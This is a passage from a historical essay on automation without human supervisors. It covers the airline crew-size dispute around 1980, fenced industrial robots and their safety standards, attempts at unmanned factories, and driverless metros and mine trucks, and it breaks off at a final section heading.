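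Most advocates of three-person crews wanted an extra margin of safety for when several things went wrong together, and did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe. A third person could look out for other aircraft, deal with interruptions from the cabin, catch mistakes, and help if a pilot collapsed. ALPA also argued that automation could add to the workload, since pilots had to monitor it and cope when it failed.

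The other side replied that a third person with too little to do would get bored and distract the pilots, that he had a poor view out of the window, and that two people check each other more closely than three. If one pilot fell ill in a two-pilot cockpit, the other could reach every control, whereas if a flight engineer collapsed, a pilot might have to leave his seat to work the engineer's panel.

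The Task Force held ten days of public hearings, visited manufacturers and regulators in the United States and Europe, rode in cockpits with both crew sizes, and had teams drawn largely from NASA and the Air Force examine the evidence. In 1980, two-crew aircraft accounted for about 24 percent of the scheduled American fleet and 42 percent of passenger departures. Accident rates had fallen sharply as two-crew aircraft became more numerous, and that year American airlines made more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. McLucas and colleagues warned that they were not implying that one trend had caused the other. Better air traffic control or more reliable aircraft could have lowered the accident rate whatever the crew size.

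Their own analysis covered 230 accidents involving American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
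| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. For crew-related accidents, two-person crews had a lower rate per departure, but three-person crews had a lower rate per hour. The rates imply that flights averaged about 1.8 hours with three-person crews and 0.9 hours with two-person crews, so counting by the hour favours the larger aircraft. The Task Force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

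Comparing crew sizes within one type of aircraft would be fairer. The Task Force compared 737s flown by crews of two and crews of three and found no significant difference, though a single type has few accidents.

Some evidence favoured three-person crews. In voluntary safety reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. In 37 percent of the near collisions that three-person crews reported and had noticed in time to act, the third member had seen the other aircraft first. The Task Force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and the expected difference did not appear in accidents or violations. It also pointed to a set of 12 approaches by three-person crews that ended in accidents, in only two of which the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation.

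McLucas and colleagues concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe" as three-person crews. This is a stronger claim than their finding that the two records were statistically indistinguishable, because accidents were so rare that a modest benefit from a third person could have gone undetected. A large benefit is unlikely, though, since two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years.

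### Measuring the work of two pilots

The other half of the dispute was about the FAA's test of workload. Douglas, the manufacturer of the DC-9-80, had listed each of the pilots' tasks and compared the time it took with the time available. Douglas and the FAA had then run a "mini-airline", in which their pilots flew realistic routes for three consecutive days, with simulated equipment failures and pilot incapacitation. The test pilots agreed that two pilots could fly the aircraft safely.

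ALPA objected that counting tasks left out mental effort, which Douglas conceded, and that the pilots' logs recorded numerous errors even though the workload never became high. It wanted to compare crews of two and three on complete flights in a simulator. McLucas and colleagues, who made up the Task Force, recommended more use of simulators but rejected this comparison. They thought training, personality and procedures vary too much between crews for any practical experiment to isolate the effect of one more person. The unions therefore could not prove that a third person helped without an experiment that the Task Force considered unworkable.

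The Task Force thought pilots' own judgement might be the best available measure of workload. But it had noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews tended to think they were. If familiarity shapes this judgement, pilots will become more comfortable with smaller crews after their airlines adopt them, whether or not the change makes flying safer.

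The three members unanimously found that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots, that the FAA had certified it properly, and that safety reasons did not justify adding a third crew member. They also agreed that the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 could "potentially" be safe with two pilots, subject to certification, and that an aircraft's size was no reason in itself for a larger crew. Very long flights, they said, would need relief crews.

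### The 767s that Boeing altered

Boeing had expected airlines to want the smaller crew. According to its *767-300 Flight Deck*, the company believed in the 1970s that the 757 and 767 needed a two-person cockpit, at least as an option, to save weight and operating costs. By the end of 1978 it was planning three cockpit layouts for the 767. *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy* (1981) reports that the two-crew and three-crew versions shared three-quarters of the replaceable units in the flight management system, so customers were not choosing between two entirely different machines.

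By the time Boeing received permission to build the 767 for a crew of two in late July 1981, thirty designed for a crew of three were already in production, according to a Harvard Business School case quoted by Heatwole (1992). By September Boeing had plans to convert those thirty and to build the new cockpit into the 31st aircraft onwards, according to *FLIGHT ENGINEER*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Wingnuts, which takes this detail from Boeing's website. Wingnuts also thought that Airbus's move to two pilots had decided the Task Force's answer in advance. Airbus certainly put commercial pressure on Boeing, but the post gives no evidence that this swayed the Task Force's three members.

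The Australian airline Ansett was the only one to order the 767 with a three-person cockpit, according to Australian Aviation's *The 767 Comes to Australia*. The cockpit could easily be converted to a two-person layout if Ansett sold the aircraft. Eastern, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member, Key.Aero reports, but the 757 also became a two-pilot aircraft.

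The third crew member was expensive. In the mid-1990s two American companies offered to convert the older Boeing 727 from a three-person crew to two, and FlightGlobal reported their claim that this would save $350,000 to $650,000 per aircraft a year in labour and support. The companies had an incentive to overstate the savings, but even the lower figure would have mattered to an airline with dozens of 727s.

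### Two pilots as the minimum

Airlines buying the 767 after July 1981 came closer to a free choice of crew size than at any earlier point in the dispute. Boeing had designed both two-pilot and three-person cockpits, regulators were willing to consider both, and nearly every customer chose the two-pilot version. Union contracts still limited some buyers, but they favoured three-person crews, so they cannot explain why so many airlines chose two. Airlines also had reason to be careful, since they were liable to injured passengers and a crash could drive away other customers. Passengers and crew still bore the worst of the harm from a crash, and they had little say in crew size.

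Airlines removed the flight engineer, whose work managing the engines and other systems had been reduced by automatic equipment and simpler controls. They kept two pilots at the controls to supervise the flight.

Airlines could not legally have cut the crew further. Federal rules set two pilots as the minimum for an airline flying large aircraft, and a requirement for a copilot on bigger airliners dated from 1931. ALPA failed to keep the third crew member and now opposes proposals for single-pilot airliners.

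A second pilot was also needed in case the other fell ill. The Task Force found 59 cases of crew members becoming incapacitated in flight on American airlines between 1971 and 1980, about six a year, and knew of no fatal accident that had resulted. Someone else had been there to fly, but with only one pilot, a serious case could have left nobody able to land, since automatic landing still needed a person to set it up and a runway with the right equipment.

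## Industrial robots behind fences, 1961 to 2026

Unlike airlines, factories that bought industrial robots seldom assigned anyone to watch the machine. They put a barrier around it instead.

### The Unimate

General Motors (GM) put the first industrial robot on an assembly line in 1961, at its plant in Trenton, New Jersey. The robot, a Unimate, unloaded a die-casting press, according to The Henry Ford's museum record *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. It followed step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum, according to Assembly Magazine. To teach it a job, a worker moved the arm to each position in turn and recorded the position. The robot then repeated the sequence until someone stopped it.

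Die casting suited a machine like this because the castings were hot and came out in the same place every time. The robot could not sense people, so it swung its arm through the same arc whether or not someone was standing in the way.

Another Unimate was doing similar work in 1984, when a death at the plant led to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. The robot took each casting from the press, dipped it in a quench tank and placed it in a trim press, a cycle of 27 programmed steps that lasted about a minute. It could complete about 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift without anyone approving any of them. An operator tended the cell, but the robot kept running whether or not he was watching.

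A caged robot works without supervision but within tight limits. It is programmed for one job and bolted to one spot. A fence keeps people out of its reach, and an interlock like the one on an elevator door stops the robot if somebody opens the gate. Driverless railways and mines later used fences in much the same way. The robot also has a kill switch, the emergency stop, which a person has to press in most cells.

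### The first deaths

In January 1979 a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, 25, the first person known to have died this way. The robot was a one-ton vehicle that fetched parts from storage shelves, not a Unimate-style arm at a press. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was thought too slow, and Williams was getting a part himself when its arm hit him in the head. According to a 1987 opinion by Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals, he had entered the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction. The opinion dates his death a day later than the museum does. In both accounts, he was there because the robot was not working properly.

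His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million. Ford became a third-party defendant but won its appeal. Workers' compensation laws in the United States generally protect employers from damages claims by their own employees, so families tend to sue the manufacturer. The employer pays for compensation insurance but may not bear the full cost of a badly arranged cell.

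In July 1981, a robot arm pushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, into a grinding machine and killed him at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He had climbed over a safety fence while the robot was still operational. Opening the gate would reportedly have cut the power. When the International Labour Organization warned about robots in 1985, it cited a 1981 death in Japan, apparently Urada's. It blamed most robot accidents on human error but also asked designers to build in protection, according to *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times.

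"Human error" is a poor explanation of the 1984 death. The employer had warned workers not to enter the robot's area and had put up a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but anyone could walk around the gate. There was a 32-inch opening, about the width of an ordinary door, between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch gap at the other end. At about one o'clock, the operator either walked around the gate or climbed through the rail, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

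CDC separately reported that he was found at about a quarter past one, pinned between the back of the robot and a steel pole. The pole was there to restrict the arm's movement, but it also created the place where the robot could trap him. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later. Pressing an emergency stop might have saved him, but he may have been trapped for several minutes before anybody saw him.

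Later Japanese accidents fit the pattern of the Williams and Urada cases. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan and found that they most often happened when people entered the working area for maintenance and inspection. A fence protects workers well during production, but someone eventually has to go inside it to repair the robot.

The American workplace-safety institute NIOSH therefore recommended that supervisors let nobody into a robot's area unless the robot was on hold, powered down or running at reduced speed. It also warned that experienced workers could grow complacent, and called for close supervision of the workers rather than the robot.

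People directly supervise a robot while teaching it a new movement, but leave it unsupervised once production starts. Under modern standards, a person who works inside the fence with the power on holds an enabling switch that stops the robot if released or squeezed too hard, and the arm moves no faster than 250 mm a second.

Keeping people out of a robot's cell does not protect them if the robot can leave it. Wanda Holbrook was inspecting a faulty section of machinery at a Michigan factory when a robot struck and killed her. Her widower alleged in a lawsuit that the robot should not have been able to reach the area she was in, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*.

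### Who put up the fences

Employers began putting up barriers before detailed rules for robots existed. Urada's employer had a fence in 1981, two years before Japan added robots to its workplace-safety ordinance. The Michigan die-casting plant had a rail and gate in 1984, two years before the first American national safety standard for robots. After the death there, the plant's owner replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

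However, these employers were not entirely free to go without a barrier, because American law already required them to guard dangerous machinery. The law did not specify how to guard a robot. Factory owners also had good commercial reasons for a fence, since a collision could damage the robot and stop production. Insurers may have pressed for fences too, but they don't appear in the accounts of these early accidents.

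From 1983, Japan required employers to provide a fence, an enclosure or an equivalent measure wherever a running robot could endanger workers. Very low-powered robots were exempt. The rule is in the industrial robots section of an ordinance that Japanese Law Translation publishes in English. In December 2013 the labour ministry changed the rules so that people could share a workspace with more powerful robots under conditions based on the international standard.

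The United States and Europe relied more on general duties and technical standards. Standards are voluntary, but following them is often the easiest way for a manufacturer to show that it has met its legal duties, and customers write them into contracts. By the 1990s a buyer in most industrial countries would have struggled to run a large robot legally without a fence or some other safeguard. The rules did not require a person to watch the robot, so buyers could run it unsupervised as long as they kept the safeguards.

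### How far away a safeguard has to be

A safeguard has to stop the robot before a person reaches it. This is mostly a question of distance, because a heavy arm takes time to stop and the person keeps moving meanwhile. ISO 13855 sets out the calculation for devices such as light curtains, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. The current version is the third edition, from ISO (2024), and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its formula:

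S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger, K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. D_DS allows for how far someone could reach past the device before it detects them, and Z is any further allowance.

If someone walks towards the robot at 1,600 mm a second and the whole system takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm before it stops. The light curtain must therefore stand at least 800 mm from the danger, plus any allowance for reaching through. If better brakes cut the stopping time to 0.25 seconds, the 800 mm falls to 400 mm, which matters where floor space is expensive.

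Hands move faster than feet, so for an approaching hand K is 2,000 mm a second. With the same half-second stop, this gives 1,000 mm. If the result exceeds 500 mm, the standard allows the designer to recalculate with K at 1,600 mm a second, which gives 800 mm in this case. The recalculated distance may not be less than 500 mm. With a stopping time of 0.28 seconds, for example, the first calculation gives 560 mm and the second gives 448 mm, so the designer must use 500 mm.

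These figures assume a walking person. Someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 1.5 metres in the half second and reach the arm before it stopped. ISO notes that the standard also does not cover objects that a machine throws out. Even a correctly placed light curtain will not stop a casting that slips from the gripper, but a strong enough fence might.

### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its new edition (ISO, 2025) was the first major revision since 2011 (Automation World, *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*). One part of the standard covers the robot, and the other covers the cell around it, including the tool and the workpiece.

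The 2011 edition explicitly required only a few safety functions for the robot, and the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function is an automatic protection, such as a monitored speed limit, that engineers must design to a stated level of reliability. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes, includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert, and sets cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects safety.

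The cybersecurity requirements follow from a change in how robots are limited. The steel pole in the 1984 cell stayed in place whatever the program did. A modern robot may rely on software to limit its arm's speed or keep it within a zone. This is still a hard limit, but anyone who can change the software may be able to remove it, so the software needs protection.

### Robots without a fence

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works near people without a full fence. It can do so in two main ways. With separation monitoring, scanners track how close a person is, and the robot slows and then stops as they approach. With force limiting, the robot may touch someone, but it moves slowly enough and stops quickly enough that the contact should not injure them.

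A simple collision model shows what force limiting costs in speed. Treat the body as a spring of stiffness k and let F be the largest permitted force. The fastest safe speed is then

v = F / √(μk), where μ = (m_r × m_h) / (m_r + m_h)

Here m_r is the effective mass of the moving arm and its load, and m_h is the effective mass of the body part it hits. Suppose the force limit is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and m_h is 40 kg. If m_r is 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the robot can move at about 0.63 metres a second. If m_r is 40 kg, μ is 20 kg and the speed drops to about 0.40 metres a second. A fenced robot can often move at two metres a second or more.

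The tool matters too, since a slow, gentle arm holding a knife is still dangerous. According to the equipment maker IDEC, the new ISO 10218 replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change makes sense because the same arm may be safe without a fence when it packs cardboard boxes and unsafe when it handles sheet metal.

Figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, show cobots growing from a very small share of the market. Plastech reports them as follows:

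| Year | Cobots installed | Share of new industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | just over 11,000 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | over 57,000 | over 10% |
| 2024 | over 64,500 | nearly 12% |

Factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) release *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Installations passed 600,000 in 2025, and the number of robots in operation reached five million, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That release does not give a share for cobots, so 2024 remains the latest year with an IFR share.

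The research firm Interact Analysis counted about 57,000 cobots shipped in 2025, up 14.5 percent, according to Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*. The IFR's figure for 2024 is higher, evidently because the two organisations count differently, so comparing the two figures would make a growing market look as if it had shrunk.

Standards are one of several plausible explanations for cobots' share, and they probably held cobots back at first, especially in Japan before the December 2013 change. But the share roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2024 while the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 remained in force, so a change in that standard cannot explain the growth.

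Space and cost partly explain why factories buy collaborative robots, or cobots. The president of a small Japanese factory told Kawasaki Robotics that space was his biggest problem and that he had never expected to be able to use a robot. He then found a two-armed cobot, launched in 2015, that could work without a fence. Kawasaki published his story to sell robots, but a small workshop plausibly has no room for a cage. Prices have also fallen slightly. By Interact's figures, cobot revenue rose 10.5 percent in 2025 while shipments rose 14.5 percent, so average revenue per cobot fell about 3.5 percent, to just over $21,000.

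Low speed and payload are probably much of the reason the share is not higher. A buyer who needs a part every six seconds gains little from avoiding a fence if the slower robot takes twelve, because he has to buy two. Car factories need arms that can carry heavy welding tools, but early cobots could lift only a few kilograms. Manufacturers are now selling more medium- and high-payload models, according to Interact, so the share may keep rising. Based on the collision model, the heavier cobots will probably have to move slowly near people or rely on scanners.

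Buyers were choosing between limiting where people could go and limiting how the robot could move, so the other 88 percent did not reject unsupervised robots. A cobot repeats its program without human approval, just as a caged robot does, and an employee working beside it is usually doing his own job rather than supervising it.

### Attempts to empty the factory

Removing the supervisor from one robot is much easier than removing people from a whole factory. GM tried to move toward factories without people in the 1980s. Under Roger Smith, chairman from 1981 to 1990, the company spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment and formed a robot company with the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc. Its showpiece assembly plant at Hamtramck, Michigan, opened in 1985 and became notorious for early breakdowns. Press reports described robots that sprayed paint on one another instead of on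 the cars.

Part of GM's difficulty was that stoppages at individual stations added up across the line. Suppose a line has 100 automatic stations, each works 99 percent of the time, and any one can stop the whole line. If the faults are independent, the line runs only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising each station to 99.9 percent brings the line to about 90 percent. A person at a station can push a misaligned part into place and carry on, whereas a robot of the 1980s would stop or make the same mistake on the next car.

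GM's joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, showed that GM could gain more by reorganising work than by replacing workers. The venture rehired many workers from a plant GM had closed. It had much less new automation, but with Toyota's methods of organising work it needed far fewer hours of labour per car than GM's ordinary plants.

Fanuc had more success with a narrower task. At its complex near Mount Fuji in the early 1980s, machine tools and robots cut metal parts through the night with nobody on the machining floor, while one person supervised from a control room. By the early 2000s, the company said some of its robot-building lines could run unattended for up to 30 days.

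Fanuc designed both the products and the machines that made them, and it made a limited range of parts in large numbers. Day workers could load enough metal blanks to last the night. If a tool broke in one machining cell, that cell could stop while the others continued, so the calculation for GM's 100 stations in a row did not apply. Fanuc might lose a few hours of one cell's output to an overnight fault. People still did maintenance, and in the early years they assembled many of the products by hand during the day.

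Tesla repeated some of GM's mistakes when it built the Model 3. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had planned a factory so automated that people would slow it down. In 2018 production fell far behind schedule, and the company removed a complicated conveyor system that delivered parts to the line. One robot had repeatedly failed to pick up the fibreglass mats that went on top of the battery pack. Engineers eventually tested the mats, found the car did not need them, and eliminated both the mats and the robot's task.

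In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. Tesla built another assembly line in a large tent, with more manual work, and at the end of June it reached its target of 5,000 Model 3s in a week. It kept its welding and painting robots. It mainly cut back automation in final assembly and parts handling, where hoses, cables and soft materials don't lie in exactly the same position twice. The law had not changed, and Tesla wanted fewer people in the factory, so this is unusually clear evidence that the machines were not good enough.

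Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing's Changping district is probably the best-known "dark factory" in coverage from 2025. It opened in 2024 with a planned capacity of about ten million phones a year, or roughly one every three seconds if it runs continuously. Xiaomi said the factory could run around the clock without production workers. Phones are small, the company controls their design, and thousands of identical units pass through each station, so conditions are closer to Fanuc's than to a car assembly line's.

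However, the published account of the factory comes largely from Xiaomi, which still employs engineers and maintenance staff there. Even if the production floor is empty, someone could be monitoring the machines from another room. To count the factory as unsupervised, one would need to know who receives the alarms, how often they step in, and how long production continues if they don't, and this information is much harder to find than the output figures.

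Most factories are far from this point. The IFR's average for 2024 was 177 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot for every 56 employees. Even in Asia, where the density was highest, there was only about one for every 49.

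## Driverless trains and mine trucks, 1981 to 2026

Trains suit automation because they cannot leave the track, and putting the track in a tunnel or on a viaduct can keep nearly everyone else off it. London's Post Office Railway, opened in 1927, carried letters and parcels with no staff on board. *Potential Benefits and Obstacles of Implementing Driverless Train Operation* (Powell, Fraszczyk and colleagues, 2016) reports that engineers in northeast Canada built the driverless Carol Lake iron ore railway in the 1960s. The first unattended passenger line opened in 1981.

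### Grades of train automation

The rail industry uses five grades of automation (GoA), which show who does each part of the driver's job.

| Grade | Starting and stopping | Doors | Disruption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Street trams |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver | Tyne and Wear Metro |
| GoA 2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver | Paris line 3 |
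| GoA 3 | Automatic | Attendant on board | Attendant on board | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Dubai Metro |

The protection at GoA 1 is a hard limit that brakes the train if it passes a red signal or goes too fast. GoA 2 is supervised automation, as on London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves while a driver watched and worked the doors. Only GoA 4 lets a train run with nobody on board.

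Some of the benefits that people credit to driverless trains are available at GoA 2, which keeps a driver in the cab. Powell and colleagues simulated the busiest section of the Tyne and Wear Metro in northeast England, which then handled 20 trains an hour. Automatic driving or better signalling alone raised this to 22, and the two together raised it to 30.

Running trains without onboard staff makes it cheaper to add a train, and the timetable no longer depends on staff rosters. A lightly used line can then run short trains every few minutes instead of long ones every 15 minutes. It is also harder for a strike to shut down the line.

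### How an unattended metro works

Older signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and admits one train to each. Many automated metros use moving blocks instead. Each train reports its position continuously, and the control system calculates how far the next one may go. Ignoring reaction time, the gap between them has to be at least

d = v² / 2a + m

where v is the speed of the following train, a is its braking rate and m is a safety margin. Tyne and Wear drivers braked at about 0.5 metres per second squared on average. At 80 km/h a train braking at that rate needs 494 metres to stop. The automatic trains on London's Central line aim for 0.75 above ground, which cuts the distance to 329 metres. With the 150-metre margin that Powell and colleagues used, the gap falls from 644 metres to 479. On slippery rails the trains have to brake more gently, and in the simulation this cut the capacity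 from 30 trains an hour to 23.

Staff or equipment must also keep passengers off the track. About 85 percent of stations on automated lines have platform doors or gates, and the rest use sensors that detect a person or object on the rails. Sensors offer weaker protection because a person can fall directly in front of a train. But passengers' misuse of the doors is typically the most common cause of delay.

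Cameras and an intercom on the train connect passengers to a control room. When a passenger sets off an alarm, the train normally continues to the next station, where staff can reach it, according to Rail Engineer. On Paris line 1, trains brake automatically when the system cannot interpret a situation, and controllers who are in doubt cut the power to the line, which stops every train on it. But a stopped metro train may have several hundred people on board, so someone still has to get it moving or get them out.

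### Counting the lines

Kobe and Osaka opened unattended lines in 1981, and Lille followed in 1983. All three used rubber-tyred trains. Copenhagen opened an unattended metro with ordinary steel wheels in 2002.

By 2000 there were 205 km of GoA 4 metro in 13 cities. In its latest count, *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), the International Association of Public Transport (UITP) reported 2,279 km in 60 cities at the end of 2023. That was 11 percent of the world's metro length and 14 percent of the world's 831 lines. GoA 4 length had grown by 75 percent since 2020, mostly in Asia. The 2023 total still fell short of UITP's forecast, in its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), that the 1,026 km open in 2018 would triple by 2023 if projects kept to schedule.

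Other counts differ considerably. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger gave only 1,686 km for 2023. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a company that sells metro operation, puts the world total above 2,300 km, with 1,000 km in China. But the China Association of Metros' *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026) counts 1,976 km in mainland China at the end of 2025, on 69 lines. Replacing RATP Dev's figure for China with this one would raise its world total to about 3,350 km, although the Chinese count includes some types of urban railway that UITP leaves out.

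None of these totals shows how many trains run without staff on board. *城市轨道交通全自动运行系统运营技术和管理规范（试行）*, a trial code for automated urban rail lines from China's Ministry of Transport, defines full automation as running without crew intervention in normal conditions, so a line can meet the definition with an employee on every train.

### Converting Paris line 1

Most unattended lines have been unattended since they opened. A city building a new metro can design the platforms, trains and signalling for GoA 4 from the start, but converting an old line means rebuilding it while people are using it.

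Paris line 1 opened in 1900 and was carrying about 750,000 passengers a day when its operator, RATP, automated it. The boards of RATP and the regional transport authority approved the project in 2004, and heavy work lasted from September 2007 to April 2011, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *L'opération d'automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012). RATP could not interrupt traffic for long, so crews worked in three-hour shifts at night, at up to 100 sites at once. They had to raise and strengthen the platforms before installing the platform doors.

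RATP planned to carry passengers in the first driverless train in June 2011, according to UITP's *Full automation of line 1 of the Paris Métro, a service project* (2010), but did not begin until November 3. For about a year after that, driverless trains shared the track with trains that had drivers. Line 1 ran only 79 percent of its peak-hour trains in November, compared with about 92 percent over 2011 as a whole, but recovered to 91 percent by late January, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012). RATP expected to finish the conversion in December 2012, more than eight years after approval.

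The project cost €600 million, which Rail Engineer breaks down into €400 million for trains, €150 million for automation and communications, and €50 million for installing platform doors. RailUK and ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today* both report that this was 4 percent more than replacing the old equipment would have cost. The extra cost would then be about €23 million, less than half the cost of the doors, so the comparison probably counted some of the doors' cost as ordinary renewal or offset it with savings elsewhere.

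Before it finished automating Paris' oldest metro line, the operator RATP forecast that automation would cut the running cost per car-kilometre by 30 percent and repay the added investment within ten years (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012, *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line*). A wider study, *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, used data that metro operators supplied on 23 lines. It estimated that unattended running could reduce staff by 30 to 70 percent. It also found higher capital costs, and only two metros had estimated a rate of return, which they put at 10 to 15 percent a year.

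Line 1 had about 250 drivers. RATP offered them work on other lines or retraining for jobs in stations or the control centre. Older drivers could stay on line 1 until they retired at the end of the conversion. Powell and colleagues report no compulsory redundancies. Management and unions signed an agreement in 2007, and by early 2012 they had signed three agreements and two amendments. The line added 42 operations supervisors, and each newly qualified supervisor received 144 days of training. Fourtune and colleagues describe settling the labour questions as a condition of going ahead, so the unions had considerable power over the project even though no law required a driver.

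RATP has since converted line 4. Work began in 2016, and the last trains with drivers ran in December 2023. The regional authority voted in December 2022 to convert line 13, and Siemens Mobility (2025) announced that it had won the contract for the control system. Cities often wait to convert a line until its trains or signalling need replacing, so a line may still have drivers simply because its equipment isn't due for replacement.

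### Staff on trains that can run without them

The Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance, found that some GoA 4 lines carried an attendant on every train. Its *Metro Automation* calls this "Attended GoA4". The formal grades are defined as if any employee on board were needed to run the train, but these attendants were there for other reasons, such as customer service.

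New lines also break down more while engineers are correcting faults, and an attendant can respond faster than staff sent from the nearest station. Some passengers want staff nearby in case of crime, as New York's elevator passengers did in 1963. Most Tyne and Wear Metro stations have no staff, so a train without a driver could leave a late-night passenger with no employee anywhere on the journey.

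Keeping an attendant can also make financial sense. Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP told RATP Dev that upgrading an old line to GoA 3 can give a good return because it avoids the cost of platform doors. Union opposition is another reason to keep attendants, but it is weak evidence of what the operator wants. In 2016 Powell and colleagues judged two British rail unions very hostile to driverless trains, although a third had negotiated with the Glasgow Subway over introducing them.

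### Driverless trucks and ore trains

Surface mines began using driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008. Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, supplied a fleet to a copper mine in Chile, and the mining company Rio Tinto began a trial that year in the Pilbara, an iron ore region of Western Australia.

The truck finds its position by satellite and follows a digital map of the mine's roads. A central computer assigns its route and reserves the stretch of road ahead, much as signalling reserves track for a train. Radar and laser scanners detect obstacles, and the truck stops if something blocks its path or it loses its radio connection. An excavator operator marks where the truck should stop to load.

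Mines keep people away from the trucks with gates, earth banks and rules about who may enter, much as factories put fences around robots. But graders, water carts and maintenance crews have to use the same roads. Their vehicles transmit their positions to the central computer, and workers in the area carry a button that stops the trucks.

This separation can fail. In 2014 a driverless truck in Western Australia turned across the path of a manned water cart, and the two collided. The state's mining regulator reported that the water cart's driver had not known where the truck was going to turn. Rio Tinto has reported no injuries attributable to its own driverless trucks, but that is the company's count. A fair safety comparison would need injuries per hour for trucks with and without drivers at similar mines.

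Rio Tinto reported in December 2017 that each of its driverless trucks had worked about 700 hours more that year than an ordinary truck, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less. This is partly because drivers take breaks and change shifts, and running a truck all week takes about four drivers working 42 hours each. In the Pilbara, the employer also has to fly many workers in and house them. Still, even though Rio Tinto favoured automation, only about a fifth of its 400 or so trucks there were driverless at the time.

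Mines worldwide probably have several thousand driverless trucks in 2026. Komatsu and the American manufacturer Caterpillar each claimed more than 600 by the end of 2024, though manufacturers' figures may include trucks that have since stopped running. Chinese mines were also adding driverless trucks quickly, and one coal mine in Inner Mongolia introduced 100 electric trucks without cabs in May 2025.

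Rio Tinto also removed the drivers from its ore trains. In July 2018 one carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore 280 km to port with nobody on board, while controllers watched from Perth, about 1,500 km away. The company finished introducing the system across its fleet of about 200 locomotives in 2019, at a reported cost of $940 million. It said trains no longer had to stop to change drivers, and employees no longer had to drive 1.5 million km a year taking drivers to and from the trains. The public level crossings have cameras, but a loaded train more than 2 km long cannot stop quickly for a car on the track. In May 2024 one of the driverless trains hit stationary wagons and derailed, injuring no one.

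### One person watching many machines

Metro and mine controllers can stop a train or truck and often restart it, but each controller is responsible for a whole fleet and may not look at a particular machine for hours. We should count this arrangement as a separate outcome because it does not fit neatly into either supervised or unsupervised automation. Driverless taxi companies later adopted a version of it.

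The arrangement saves labour as long as the machines need help at different times. Suppose a metro has 50 trains, and each needs five minutes of a controller's attention every ten hours. That is 250 minutes of work in every 600, so one controller could do it and be idle more than half the time. If a signalling fault then stops 20 trains at once, the last one waits 95 minutes before the controller gets to it. Five controllers would reduce that wait to 15 minutes, but on a normal day they would have very little to do, and Bainbridge's warnings about boredom and fading skills would apply.

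Operators therefore need staff who can reach the trains as well as staff watching screens. RATP positioned mobile teams every four or five stations during the conversion of line 1. The Community of Metros found that unattended lines were generally more reliable than conventional ones, but that incidents on them could be harder to manage.

The same arrangement makes it easy to add service. On the evening of January 9, 2012, a failure on a regional line sent crowds onto line 1, and RATP ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16. If every train had needed a driver, RATP would have had to find 16 more drivers at short notice.

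### Why these buyers gave up the driver

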